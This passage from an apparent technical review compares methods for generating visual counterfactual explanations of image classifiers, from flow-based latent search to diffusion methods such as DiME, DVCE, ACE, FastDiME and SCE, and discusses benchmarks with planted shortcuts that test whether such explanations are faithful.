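- LPIPS, a perceptual distance between the two images based on the features of an ordinary network.

All the methods in the comparison reached the target class every time. On handwritten digits, PLACE had the best average log density (higher is better), at −120.66, against −134.11 for Clarity and −135.67 for REVISE, but its images were slightly farther from their queries. Its higher density is expected, because the search optimises the quantity that the test measures.

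The results for adding or removing smiles on CelebA faces are more surprising.

| Method | LPIPS distance | FID | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.244 | 105.01 | −2210.19 |
| REVISE | 0.952 | 442.67 | −1909.05 |
| PLACE | 0.210 | 124.27 | −1950.56 |

REVISE's codes had the highest density, but its images were by far the worst on both of the other measures, so a high density under the flow doesn't guarantee a realistic face. The paper doesn't explain this result, but the reason may be that when codes are long, those with the highest density aren't typical. In a standard bell-shaped distribution over 512 numbers, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 23 units away from it. A search can therefore reach a code with a higher density than any real face's code. Requiring the density to be close to that of real codes, instead of as high as possible, might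 avoid this.

The density term has the same limitation as the other realism penalties. An on-manifold adversarial example can have an ordinary code, which the flow will give a good score. The LPIPS term doesn't solve this, since its features come from a network without robust training. Lenkiewicz and colleagues compared PLACE only with other searches through an autoencoder and left a comparison with diffusion models for later work.

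## Sending gradients through diffusion and flow-matching models, 2022–2026

A diffusion model generates an image over dozens or hundreds of steps, removing a little noise at each, so a search can push the image toward the wanted class many times instead of relying on the single pass of an autoencoder or a GAN. The search can also start from a partly noisy copy of the query instead of a short code, which preserves much of the detail that autoencoders lose. But almost all the intermediate images contain noise, which makes an ordinary classifier's gradients unreliable.

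### Noising, denoising and guidance

Adding noise to an image *x* takes one line of arithmetic:

*x*ₜ = √*α* *x* + √(1 − *α*) *ε*,

where *ε* is a grid of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and *α* is the share of the original signal's variance that remains. At the first step *α* is close to 1, and at the last it is close to 0, leaving almost pure noise. When *α* is 0.25, the image has half its original contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87.

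A network trained to estimate *ε* from *x*ₜ is used to remove the noise. At each step, the model uses this estimate to calculate the mean *μ* of the next, slightly cleaner image, then samples that image with a small variance *Σ*. Starting from pure noise produces a new photograph. Counterfactual methods start partway through the process, from a noisy version of the query, so the picture keeps its layout but its finer details can change.

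Guidance steers this process toward a class. Dhariwal and Nichol, who introduced it for image generation in 2021, replaced the average *μ* at each step by

*μ* − *Σ* ∇*L*(*x*ₜ),

where *L* is a classifier's loss for the wanted class. They trained their classifier on noisy images for this purpose. Someone explaining a hospital's network can't do that, because retraining would produce a different network.

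*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) compared gradients taken on noisy and clean images, using a small set of celebrity faces. Searching with gradients taken directly on the noisy images changed only 19.7 per cent of predictions. Noising and denoising without any guidance changed 8.6 per cent, so the noisy gradients added little. The unguided result is also a reason for caution, because those predictions changed without any search, as happened with reconstructions from autoencoders. The paper's own method, DiME, which takes its gradients on clean images, changed 97.9 per cent.

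### The one-step clean estimate

The quickest way to get a clean image is to solve the noising formula for *x*. If the network's noise estimate is *ε̂*, the clean estimate is

*x̂* = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − *α*) *ε̂*) / √*α*.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, *α* is 0.25 and the noise at that pixel is 1. The noisy pixel is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.87 × 1, or about 1.27. If the network estimates the noise as 0.9, which is 0.1 too low, the estimate of the clean pixel is about 0.97, which is 0.17 too high.

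Dividing by √*α* also enlarges the gradient. When *α* is 0.25 and the noise estimate is held fixed, raising a noisy pixel by 0.01 raises the clean estimate by 0.02, so the gradient with respect to the noisy image is twice the gradient with respect to the clean one. The factor is only 1.1 when *α* is 0.81, but it is 10 when *α* is 0.01. At 0.01, an error in the noise estimate also becomes almost ten times as large in the clean estimate, so the gradient is enlarged most at the noise levels where the clean estimate is least accurate.

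The noise estimate depends on the noisy image, so an exact derivative has to pass back through the denoising network as well as the classifier. This takes more memory and time than treating the estimate as fixed.

*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) tested the one-step estimate on classifiers for ImageNet photographs. Removing the estimate lowered the flip rate from 95 to 37 per cent for ConvNeXt and from 90 to 35 per cent for Swin. It made no difference for two classifiers whose training had included noisy images, which supports the explanation that unfamiliar noise is the problem.

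### DiME and full denoising at every step

DiME uses a slower but sharper clean image. The search runs as follows:

1. Add noise to the query, up to step 60 of a 200-step schedule.
2. From the current noisy image, run the diffusion model without guidance until no noise remains.
3. On the resulting clean image, compute the gradient of the classifier's loss and of a perceptual distance from the query.
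4. Divide this gradient by √*α* and use it to guide one denoising step of the noisy image.
5. Return to step 2, until the guided image is itself clean.

If the result doesn't have the wanted class, the search starts again with a larger weight on the classifier's loss.

The inner runs get shorter as the noise falls, so the total is about 60 + 59 + … + 1, or 1,830 passes through the denoiser. Jeanneret and colleagues report about 1,800 for one explanation. They never differentiate through these passes, because storing everything the exact derivative needs would take too much memory. Dividing by √*α* is their substitute, and it assumes that denoising roughly reverses the noising formula. (Two later papers describe DiME as backpropagating through the whole chain, which the original explicitly avoids.)

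Each clean image is also a random draw, so the gradient can change direction at every step. The method relies on these changes averaging out over the 60 steps. One benefit of the randomness is that repeated runs give visibly different counterfactuals for the same face.

On CelebA faces, DiME had an FID of 3.17 when changing smiles, compared with 29.4 for DiVE, the autoencoder search designed to avoid trivial counterfactuals. With its published settings, DiVE changed only 44.6 per cent of the smile predictions. With more search steps, it changed 92 per cent, but its FID rose to 36.8. Diffusion clearly produced better pictures, though this FID compares the counterfactuals with the photographs they were made from, so a method can also improve its score by leaving most of the image unchanged.

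Stopping guidance as soon as the prediction changed succeeded in 97.3 per cent of cases, almost as often as the full method. But the classifier then gave the target class an average probability of only 0.65, compared with 0.92 when guidance continued to the end.

### DVCE and the robust helper

An ordinary classifier's gradient can be hard to interpret even when it is computed on clean images. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) guided a diffusion model with the gradient of a Swin network, computed on the one-step estimate of the clean image. The network's prediction changed but the photographs hardly did, because the diffusion model had let through a pattern too faint to notice.

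DVCE adds a second, robust classifier. At each step, it computes both classifiers' gradients on the current estimate of the clean image. If the robust gradient is within 30 degrees of the explained classifier's gradient, DVCE uses it unchanged. Otherwise, DVCE rotates the robust gradient toward the explained classifier's gradient until the angle between them is 30 degrees. This step is called cone projection because the allowed directions form a cone around the explained classifier's gradient.

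If the explained classifier's gradient is (1, 0) and the robust classifier's is (0, 1), the projected direction is (cos 30°, sin 30°), or about (0.87, 0.5). A small move in that direction raises the explained classifier's score 87 per cent as fast as an equal move along its own gradient. But the second component comes entirely from the robust classifier and, to first order, has no effect on the explained classifier's score.

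DVCE then scales the direction to a fixed length, so its step size doesn't change as the gradient grows with noise. It does the same for the gradient of the Manhattan distance from the query. This let DVCE use one set of weights for all images and classifiers, whereas an earlier diffusion-based editor needed tuning for each photograph. DVCE starts from the midpoint of a 200-step schedule.

DVCE could handle ImageNet, with its thousand classes, when most generative methods were limited to faces or a few categories. In a study with 20 people, participants saw meaningful changes toward the target class in 62 per cent of DVCE's images, compared with 48.4 per cent for a pixel search. They found only 34.7 per cent of DVCE's images realistic. Both methods used a robust classifier because the pixel search needs one, so DVCE ran without the cone. The results therefore don't measure how well the cone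 works for ordinary classifiers. Augustin and colleagues show example images for those classifiers.

### How much comes from the helper

Väth's team measured the cone's effect by running DVCE on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so its counterfactuals shouldn't show features of the target class. But five other classifiers placed between 14 and 23 per cent of the resulting images in that class, compared with between 0 and 4 per cent without the cone. The robust helper had added features of leopards, pizzas or volcanoes that the random network couldn't recognise.

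Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every image that doesn't change the explained classifier's own prediction. This check would have removed all the random network's images, but it wouldn't solve the problem for a working classifier. An image may pass because a faint pattern from the classifier's own gradient changes the prediction, even though the leopard spots come from the robust gradient.

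For ConvNeXt, DVCE succeeded on 95 per cent of images with the cone and 83 per cent without it. Other classifiers also assigned the target class to 28 to 54 per cent of images with the cone, but only 1 to 20 per cent without it. Väth's team concludes that the cone is critical for producing real counterfactuals rather than adversarial examples. The result for the random network leaves open a less favourable explanation, that the helper produced the object while ConvNeXt responded to something else, since this would lead to the same agreement between classifiers.

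Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) also found in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* that the helper classifier distorts DVCE's explanations. Whenever the two classifiers' gradients are more than 30 degrees apart, the projected direction lies at the edge of the cone, where the helper has as much influence as the method allows.

### Filtering the gradient instead

Farid's team wanted to do without the robust helper classifier, partly because training one requires data that may be private. Their method, LDCE, uses a latent diffusion model, which adds and removes noise in an autoencoder's code instead of in pixels. They first tried an ordinary gradient search in that autoencoder's latent space, but it produced only invisible, adversarial changes. Cohen's team had a similar problem with large codes on chest X-rays.

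LDCE's diffusion model can take a class label or a short text as an extra input. The difference between its noise estimates with and without the label points toward images of that class, so it works like a classifier's gradient. At each position in the latent code, LDCE compares this direction with the gradient of the classifier being explained, and sets that gradient to zero if the angle between them exceeds a threshold. The remaining gradient comes only from the classifier being explained, but the diffusion model determines which parts remain.

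On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the filter lowered the FID from 21.7 to 14.0 but also reduced the flip rate from 98.4 to 83.1 per cent. The lost flips may include many adversarial examples, which the team meant to remove, but also accurate explanations. If a classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag, its gradient at the tag will not match that of a diffusion model that has never linked horses with tags, and the filter will remove that part of the gradient.

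LDCE did expose some real errors. Farid's team took photographs that a standard classifier got wrong and searched for changes that would correct its predictions. For young bald eagles, the search added the white head that these birds don't yet have. The changes also suggested that the classifier confused painted wooden spoons with maracas, and closed-toe sandals with running shoes. The team then collected 50 photographs of each from the internet, and the classifier got 88, 74 and 48 per cent of them wrong. Retraining its last layer on half the photographs reduced the errors on the other half. These results are good evidence that the errors are real because neither the new photographs nor the error rates depend on the diffusion model.

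### ACE and the attack through a denoiser

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, turned the arrangement around. DiME steers the diffusion process with the classifier. Their second method, ACE, runs an adversarial attack on the ordinary, noise-free image and places a diffusion model in front of the classifier as a filter. It minimises

ℓ(*f*(*F*(*x′*)), *y′*) + *λ* *d*(*x′*, *x*),

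where ℓ is the loss for the wanted class and *F* adds a little noise to the candidate image and then removes it again. On the faces, *F* went only to step 5 of a 50-step schedule. If the attack adds a faint haze, *F* should wash most of it out before the image reaches the classifier. A change has to survive the filter to lower the loss, which favours visible ones.

The search needs 50 attack steps, and at each one the gradient passes back through all five denoising steps. This gives the exact gradient, unlike DiME's shortcut, but uses a lot of memory. Each explanation takes about 500 denoiser passes.

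The filter also alters things the classifier doesn't use, such as hair. ACE's second stage therefore marks the pixels that changed most, widens this region slightly and restores everything outside it. To avoid a visible seam, it adds noise to the whole image again and denoises it. At every step, it replaces everything outside the region with an equally noisy copy of the query, so the final image matches the query there.

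On CelebA smiles, ACE's FID was 1.27, against 3.17 for DiME, but a good part of ACE's apparent lead in realism came from restoring the background. A score based on unchanged pixels is a poor measure of the changed ones, so the team proposed a stricter version. They split the photographs into two sets, made counterfactuals from one and compared them with the other, so that no counterfactual was scored against its own query. This narrowed the gap to 3.97 for ACE against 4.89 for DiME. On larger faces, the ordinary FID was 3.21 for ACE and 18.1 for DiME, and the stricter FID was 20.2 and 27.7.

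The team also tested two of its explanations on real people. Many counterfactuals that changed "young" to "old" added a frown, so the team photographed someone without and then with a frown, and the prediction changed. Other counterfactuals suggested that the classifier confused high cheekbones with smiling. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. These are single cases, but they show that the classifier responds to such changes even when no generator is involved.

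ACE also has a regression variant. Ha and Bender based the pixel search for their age network on it.

### When the denoiser undoes the change

The attack finds a change that survives one particular filter, which denoises in a few coarse steps, but the change may not survive a finer schedule. When Jeanneret's team denoised their unfinished smile counterfactuals with all the original steps, the flip rate fell from 99.82 to 93.37 per cent. In the cases that no longer flipped, the denoiser had presumably replaced the change with something more ordinary.

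The restoring stage carries a similar risk because it runs without the classifier. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, point out that the label could change back while ACE fills in the picture. The 2023 paper on ACE reports success on at least 95 per cent of images for every version of the method. Weng's team used the same classifier and diffusion model and measured success rates of 84.3 per cent for smiles and 77.5 per cent for age with the L2 version, and 97.6 and 96.2 per cent with the Manhattan-distance version.

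A denoiser can also erase unusual details in the query. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that DiME couldn't reproduce the exact shape of hands or pendants. If a classifier relied on a pendant, its prediction could change because the denoiser had redrawn the pendant, and a researcher might wrongly attribute that change to the search.

### FastDiME and the cost of an explanation

FastDiME, from Weng's team, replaces DiME's inner runs with the one-step clean estimate. It computes the classifier's gradient on this estimate and uses that gradient in place of the one on the noisy image, without passing it back through the denoiser. Each guided step then needs one pass through the denoiser instead of up to 60.

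The estimate is blurry at high noise because it averages all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. This blur matters more when the class depends on fine texture, since the average may not contain that texture until most of the noise is gone. Averaging also removes the randomness of DiME's separate draws. In a two-dimensional example with two clusters of points, FastDiME took a more direct path to the target cluster than DiME.

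FastDiME also moves ACE's mask into the search. At every step in the second half of denoising, it compares the clean estimate with the query, marks where they differ, and resets everything else to the query with matching noise. The classifier continues to guide the search after each reset, so later steps can correct a reset that undoes the change.

The next table shows how the five methods differ in the gradient they use.

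| Method | What the classifier receives | How the gradient gets back | Other influence on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | A fully denoised image | Division by √*α* | None |
| DVCE | The one-step estimate | Through the denoiser once | A robust classifier |
| ACE | The candidate after light noising and denoising | Through every filter step | None |
| FastDiME | The one-step estimate | Used directly, without the denoiser | None |
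| LDCE | The decoded one-step estimate | Through the decoder and the denoiser | The diffusion model's idea of the class |

Weng's team measured the following times for 1,000 small CelebA faces on a single graphics card. The other figures are for changing smiles on the full test.

| Method | Time | FID | Stricter FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 12 h 10 min | 3.17 | 4.89 | 97.2% |
| ACE, Manhattan distance | 2 h 18 min | 1.27 | 3.97 | 97.6% |
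| FastDiME | 46 min | 4.18 | 6.13 | 99.0% |
| FastDiME, longest version | 1 h 31 min | 3.24 | 5.23 | 98.9% |

Without its mask, FastDiME took 36 minutes and was 20 times as fast as DiME, which is the speed-up the paper advertises. With the mask, it was about 16 times as fast. ACE needed eight times as much graphics memory as either DiME or FastDiME. On chest X-rays, FastDiME's images were more realistic than DiME's by FID (61.4 against 73.3) and closer to the query, but they shifted the classifier's output slightly less.

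Farid and colleagues report that LDCE took 39 seconds per ImageNet photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, compared with about 53 for DVCE and 184 for ACE. These times come from 2023 hardware and code, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times.

Most of FastDiME's remaining failures occurred because the classifier was easy to fool, which a faster method can't fix. A slight alteration to the image changes such a classifier's prediction, and its gradient then gives little further guidance. When the target is a smile, the result counts as a success even though the person in the picture may still not be smiling. Weng and colleagues suggest using a robust classifier when the goal is to generate images, but not when it is to explain a given classifier.

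### What the generator adds

A diffusion model trained on celebrity faces learns which features occur together. If smiling faces in its training photographs more often wear make-up, the model may also add make-up when the search moves a face toward a smile. The reader then can't tell whether the classifier responds to the make-up.

In their first paper, Jeanneret's team treated such extra changes partly as a virtue, because a classifier may have learned several correlated attributes, and a good explanation should then change several of them. Earlier researchers had counted how many facial attributes a counterfactual changed and preferred low counts. The team therefore proposed a measure called correlation difference. For each attribute, it compares the correlation with the target attribute in the dataset's labels to the correlation between the changes to the two attributes across all the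 counterfactuals. It then adds up the gaps. A lower total means the counterfactuals reproduce the dataset's correlations more closely. DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE 2.36, so the large difference in image quality brought almost no gain on this measure.

But the classifier hasn't necessarily learned the dataset's correlations, and ACE's own tests show how the measure can mislead. ACE's smile counterfactuals had a correlation difference of 3.05 before the final denoising, which runs the diffusion model over them once more, and 1.68 after it. The number of changed attributes stayed about the same. Jeanneret and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that the generative model captures the dependencies between attributes. But the final denoising used no information from the classifier, so the improvement came from what the generator had learned about faces and can't be evidence about what the classifier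 learned.

The same problem could do more harm in medicine. Weng's team wanted to remove pacemakers from chest X-rays without changing anything else. Patients with pacemakers often have heart disease, so a generator that removes the pacemaker might also draw a healthier heart. To reduce this risk, the team trained the classifier that guided the removal only on X-rays of patients with heart disease. The classifier could then learn to tell patients with pacemakers from those without, but not sick patients from healthy ones. The mask also helped, though some results still changed more than the targeted feature. Measuring how well DiME, ACE and FastDiME find a planted shortcut requires a separate test, using a classifier whose rule the experimenters know.

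### Restricting the change to a region

Suppose a counterfactual removes the smile from a face but also darkens the hair and smooths the background. Most people will attribute the new prediction to the mouth, because that is what they expected. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024) argue in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* that, for this reason, explanations whose changes aren't confined to a fixed region keep people from drawing explicit conclusions and even encourage confirmation bias.

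Their method first sets the region to be edited, which the user can draw by hand or let an automatic method choose. It then treats the task as inpainting. A generative model fills the region to match its surroundings, and a signal from the classifier guides the filling so that it also changes the prediction. The generative model is a Schrödinger bridge, a relative of diffusion models that learns to turn one kind of image into another instead of always starting from noise.

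If only the mouth may change and the prediction changes, then altering the mouth is enough to change it for that face. The hair and the background can't have contributed. By comparison, ACE's mask comes from the search itself, so it shows where the changes ended up but doesn't test a claim made beforehand. (STEEX had offered a similar option for street scenes in 2022.)

A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it could mean either that the classifier doesn't use the mouth or that the generator can't draw a mouth that would change the prediction. Even a successful search doesn't show what within the region mattered. The new mouth may differ in shape, teeth and lipstick, and even a small region can contain a faint adversarial pattern. Some features, such as age and lighting, affect the whole face and can't be confined to a region.

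*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) chooses small, important regions before the search and masks the diffusion model during denoising. It also removes the parts of the classifier's gradient that fall on the background, which lets it take more attack steps. It still differentiates the classifier under study, but needs no robust helper model. The explanation now depends largely on which regions are chosen. If they leave out the corner with the copyright tag, the search can't find the tag.

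*MaskDiME* (2026) returns to choosing the region during the search. It uses the classifier's gradients to set two masks that adapt during denoising, and it requires no additional training. The user doesn't have to choose a region, but the method loses the advantage of having one fixed beforehand.

### Other routes since 2025

Goldwasser and Hooker's Counterfactual Attacks (April 2025) follows the classifier's plain latent gradient through whatever generative model is available, so the classifier receives only finished images, not a long chain of noisy ones. It then adds a step that uses a second dataset, which describes images by named features, to estimate how much each feature changed between the query and the counterfactual. Averaging these scores over many images gives a list of the features that drive the classifier in general. But the scores reflect everything that changed, including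 whatever the generator added.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, from July 2025, tries to prevent such additions by steering the search away from factors that are only spuriously related to the class. It is also an attack that uses the classifier's gradients. The steering is an improvement for someone who wants a clean picture of a smile, but it could remove evidence that someone debugging a classifier needs, because the classifier may be using a spurious factor such as the copyright tag.

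LeapFactual, from October 2025, uses flow matching instead of the gradient of the explained model. Flow matching trains a generative network to predict a velocity for every point and time. Following these velocities forward turns noise into an image, and following them backward turns the image back into noise. In conditional flow matching, the velocities also depend on a label, so one can run an image backward under its current label and then forward under the desired one. This keeps what the two classes share and replaces what distinguishes them.

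This avoids both noisy gradients and the plateaus where a confident classifier's gradient vanishes. It also works when the labels come from a source without derivatives, such as volunteers sorting photographs for a research project. But its link to the model is less direct, as with GANterfactual-RL for game-playing agents. The flow learns what images with each label look like, so the transport itself doesn't respond to quirks of the model that those labels don't reveal. Running the explained model on the finished image shows whether the label has changed, but not which part of the edit changed it.

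A mask can't separate properties such as a tumour's shape, size and texture, because all three occupy the same pixels. In July 2026, Oueslati and colleagues addressed this problem with a search over concepts. Changing one concept at a time could separate these properties, provided the diffusion model can make a tumour larger without also changing its texture.

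## Testing counterfactuals where the right answer is known, 2025–2026

Most comparisons of image counterfactuals still score them on flip rate, closeness to the query and realism. Oueslati and colleagues, for example, judged their 2026 method on CelebA by how often it changed the prediction and how close the results stayed to the photographs. But a counterfactual can score well on all these measures and still give the wrong explanation. Suppose a classifier uses a copyright tag in the corner to decide whether someone is smiling. A search might produce a picture with a convincingly relaxed mouth and a faint pattern over the tag. The pattern flips the prediction, but anyone comparing the two pictures will conclude that the classifier uses the mouth.

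Nobody can catch this mistake on ordinary data, because nobody knows what the classifier uses. Experimenters therefore plant a shortcut by training a classifier on images in which a misleading cue nearly always accompanies the right label. They then test it on images in which the cue and the label vary independently. With two classes, a classifier that relies entirely on the cue gets half of these test images right, so an accuracy near 50 per cent suggests that it has learned the shortcut. A good explanation of that classifier should show the cue changing.

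In 2018, Joshi and colleagues planted a link between gender and hair colour, and in 2021, Rodríguez and colleagues planted one between gender and smiles. In June 2025, Bender and colleagues used this approach to test three diffusion methods, ACE, DiME and FastDiME, and their own new method.

### Squares, copyright tags and tissue slides

The simplest images, called Square, vary in only four ways: the brightness of a small square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The right label depends on whether the square's brightness is above 0.5. In the training images, a bright square usually comes with a bright background. The background covers more pixels and never moves, so its brightness is easier to learn, and the classifier relies on it.

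The team also pasted a copyright tag into the corner of CelebA faces so that the tag correlated with smiling. They planted the last shortcut in Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue for detecting tumours. All the malignant training samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. Hospitals use different scanners and stains, so a classifier can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the cancer.

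Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, measured how strongly classifiers rely on such shortcuts. When the correlation between cue and label was 0.96, the classifiers correctly classified 51.1 per cent of balanced Square images, 51.3 per cent of faces with the tag and 55.3 per cent of tissue slides.

### Six measures

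The June 2025 evaluation uses six measures:

- **Flip rate** = *F*/*N*, where *N* is the number of queries and *F* the number of counterfactuals that flip the classifier.
- **Non-adversarial rate** = *C*/*F*, where *C* is the number of those flips that also flip a distilled copy. To make the copy, the team trains a new network, with different starting weights, to imitate the classifier. A pattern that exploits accidents in one network's weights should fail on the copy.
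- **Dominant rate** = *R*actual/*R*true. *R*true is how often the classifier follows its stronger cue over the weaker one, and *R*actual is how often the counterfactuals change that stronger cue.
- **Sparsity** = 1 − avg|Δ|/max|Δ|, where Δ lists the changes in meaningful factors, such as CelebA's 40 facial attributes. The average leaves out the largest change.
- **Diversity** = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂), for two counterfactuals of the same query.
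- **Gain** = (accuracy after − accuracy before)/error before, where the team retrains the classifier using the counterfactuals.

Suppose a Square counterfactual changes the background by 0.6, the square by 0.1 and neither of the two position coordinates. The three smaller changes average 0.033, so the sparsity is 1 − 0.033/0.6, or 0.94. The diversity is 0.84 if a second counterfactual changes only the square, and zero if it makes the same changes as the first.

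The dominant rate should be 100 per cent, and a higher rate is not better. If the classifier follows the background 80 per cent of the time, the counterfactuals should change the background about 80 per cent of the time.

To measure the gain, the experiment replaces the human user with an "oracle", a network trained on data without the shortcut. When a counterfactual flips the classifier but the oracle still gives the original label, the image joins the training set with that label. Adding a face that lost its tag but kept its smile therefore trains the classifier to ignore the tag. If retraining raises the accuracy from 50 to 95 per cent, the error falls from 50 to 5 per cent, a gain of 90 per cent.

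### Flips that do not carry over

The table gives results for ResNet-18 classifiers, which are small, standard image networks. SCE (Smooth Counterfactual Explorer) is the team's own method. The third column of numbers gives the share of all queries that flipped both networks, which is the flip rate multiplied by the non-adversarial rate.

| Test and method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Flipped both | Dominant rate | Gain |
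|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19.0% | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Tag, DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| Tag, FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.5% | 86.6% | 8.3% |
| Tag, SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Square, ACE | 3.4% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Square, DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Square, FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 8.8% | 7.4% | −3.3% |
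| Square, SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 93.4% |
| Slides, ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 16.5% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| Slides, DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 41.5% | 2.1% | −3.8% |
| Slides, FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 46.5% | 64.5% | 16.3% |
| Slides, SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 53.0% | 64.8% | 22.0% |

On the faces with the tag, seven of every eight of DiME's flips failed on the copy, and its counterfactuals were almost useless for repairing the classifier, even though its flip rate of 88.5 per cent would look excellent in an ordinary comparison. ACE flipped far fewer predictions but had a much higher gain.

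DiME's dominant rate on Square was zero. The classifier relied mainly on the background, but none of DiME's successful counterfactuals changed the background as they should have, so a reader would have had no sign of the real shortcut.

Distance penalties may contribute to this kind of error. In a 64-by-64-pixel image with an 8-by-8 square, changing the background's brightness by 0.5 gives a Manhattan distance of 2,016, while changing the square's brightness by the same amount gives 32. A search that penalises pixel changes will therefore tend to alter the square even if the classifier hardly uses it. Bender's team designed Square partly to expose this bias.

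ACE's perfect non-adversarial rate on Square is weak evidence that it is faithful, because the rate is based on only 3.4 per cent of the queries. A method that rarely succeeds can still look faithful by this measure.

SCE did not beat the other methods on every measure. On plain smiling, with no planted tag, it flipped 81 per cent of predictions, while the other three methods flipped 99 or 100 per cent. Only 75 per cent of its queries flipped both networks, compared with 78 for FastDiME, 91 for DiME and 97 for ACE. On the slides it had the lowest flip rate, 53 per cent, and its lead in gain was less than six points. The June 2025 paper describes SCE's gain as higher "by a wide margin on all datasets", which overstates its lead on the slides.

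When the team replaced ResNet-18 with a vision transformer, a larger network of a different design, SCE's gain with the tag fell from 69.6 to 30.9 per cent. That was still higher than ACE's 16.0 per cent, and the other two methods had gains near zero. On blond hair, SCE and DiME flipped about the same share of predictions (91 and 92 per cent), but 97.8 per cent of SCE's flips carried over to the copy, compared with 64.1 per cent of DiME's.

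### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

SCE starts by training a surrogate of the classifier with a smoother output. The surrogate learns to match the classifier on adversarial examples and on blends of two images, with slightly softened labels. It also uses activation functions with gentler bends. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Add noise to the candidate image, remove it with a diffusion model, and run the surrogate on the result.
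2. Pass the gradient back through the denoiser and change the candidate a little.
3. Block any change that repeats an earlier counterfactual for the same query.
4. Restore the regions that have barely changed to their original state.
5. Stop if the original classifier has changed its decision.

A classifier for Square might give a probability of 0 when the background's brightness is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above. At a brightness of 0.6, the gradient would be zero, so a gradient search would have no direction to follow. But the classifier's average output is 0.75 over brightnesses from 0.4 to 0.8, and 0.625 over brightnesses from 0.35 to 0.75. This average falls as the background darkens, so moving down its gradient leads toward the boundary. Computing such averages over whole images would take too long, and the surrogate achieves a similar effect with less computation.

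ACE restores unchanged regions only at the end, but SCE restores them at every step, so its search can correct a restoration that undoes the flip in prediction. SCE also penalises the Manhattan distance from the query.

The blocking step, which the team calls a lock, makes SCE search for a second counterfactual. If the first darkens the background, the second has to change something else, such as the square. On faces, one counterfactual for a blond-hair classifier might change the hair and the next might make the person look more male. The experiments produced one or two counterfactuals per query.

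Bender and colleagues removed the components one at a time on Square.

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 95.5% | 93.4% |
| Without smoothing | 2.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% |
| Without the denoiser | 48.5% | 41.4% | 55.1% | 74.8% | 32.8% |
| Without restoration or distance penalty | 100.0% | 93.6% | 25.8% | 6.5% | 68.7% |
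| Without locks | 98.0% | 89.0% | 90.5% | 7.4% | 89.9% |

Without smoothing, SCE is similar to ACE, and its flip rate of 2 per cent is close to ACE's 3.4 per cent. The surrogate therefore seems to account for most of SCE's lead over ACE on Square. Giving ACE and DiME the same surrogate would test this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. Without the denoiser, the search still flipped about half of the predictions, but most of those flips failed on the copy.

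The locks matter more for diversity than for repairing the classifier. Removing them cut diversity from 95.5 to 7.4 per cent but lowered the gain from repair by only 3.5 points. All these figures come from the simplest dataset, where the classifier can use only two cues.

### Searching one copy and scoring on another

SCE follows the gradient of one distilled copy of the classifier, and its non-adversarial rate is measured on another. The stopping rule uses the original classifier, so SCE's counterfactuals do change that classifier's prediction. But a search on one copy is likely to find changes that also affect other copies, which raises the non-adversarial rate. ACE, DiME and FastDiME follow the original classifier's gradient, which also reflects quirks specific to that classifier. Part of SCE's lead on this measure may therefore come from searching on a distilled copy. Zaher and colleagues'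 geodesic method had a similar advantage, because both its search and its scoring used robust networks.

The gain doesn't have this bias, and SCE also did well on that measure. Several of the same researchers later described a deeper weakness in the copy test. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) point out that a pattern that fools every network trained on the same data will pass the test without changing anything meaningful. If the pattern also misleads the oracle, it can score well on sparsity and diversity.

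They found signs of this in SCE's own pictures. On a blond-hair classifier with a planted gender shortcut, 96.5 per cent of SCE's counterfactuals flipped both networks' predictions. But in a random sample of sixteen, many had masks or textures painted over the face. The 2025 paper had presented similar pictures more favourably, counting heavy make-up over the mouth and a black outline around the face as ways to reduce a smile. Both descriptions may be correct, since the classifier may respond to a black outline. But it's hard to see what someone could learn from the outline about how the classifier recognises smiles.

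The 2026 team had its own newer method to promote, but two of its members had helped create SCE, which makes the criticism more credible.

### How much the gain can show

The 2026 paper treats the gain as the most important measure because its last step is accuracy on real images. Its claim that a meaningless edit can't raise the gain, because such an edit teaches the classifier nothing, seems too strong. Adversarial training uses images with a faint pattern added and their original labels, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that this changes a network considerably. If the pattern slightly darkens the background of a Square image, retraining could teach the classifier to ignore the background, even though nobody could see the change.

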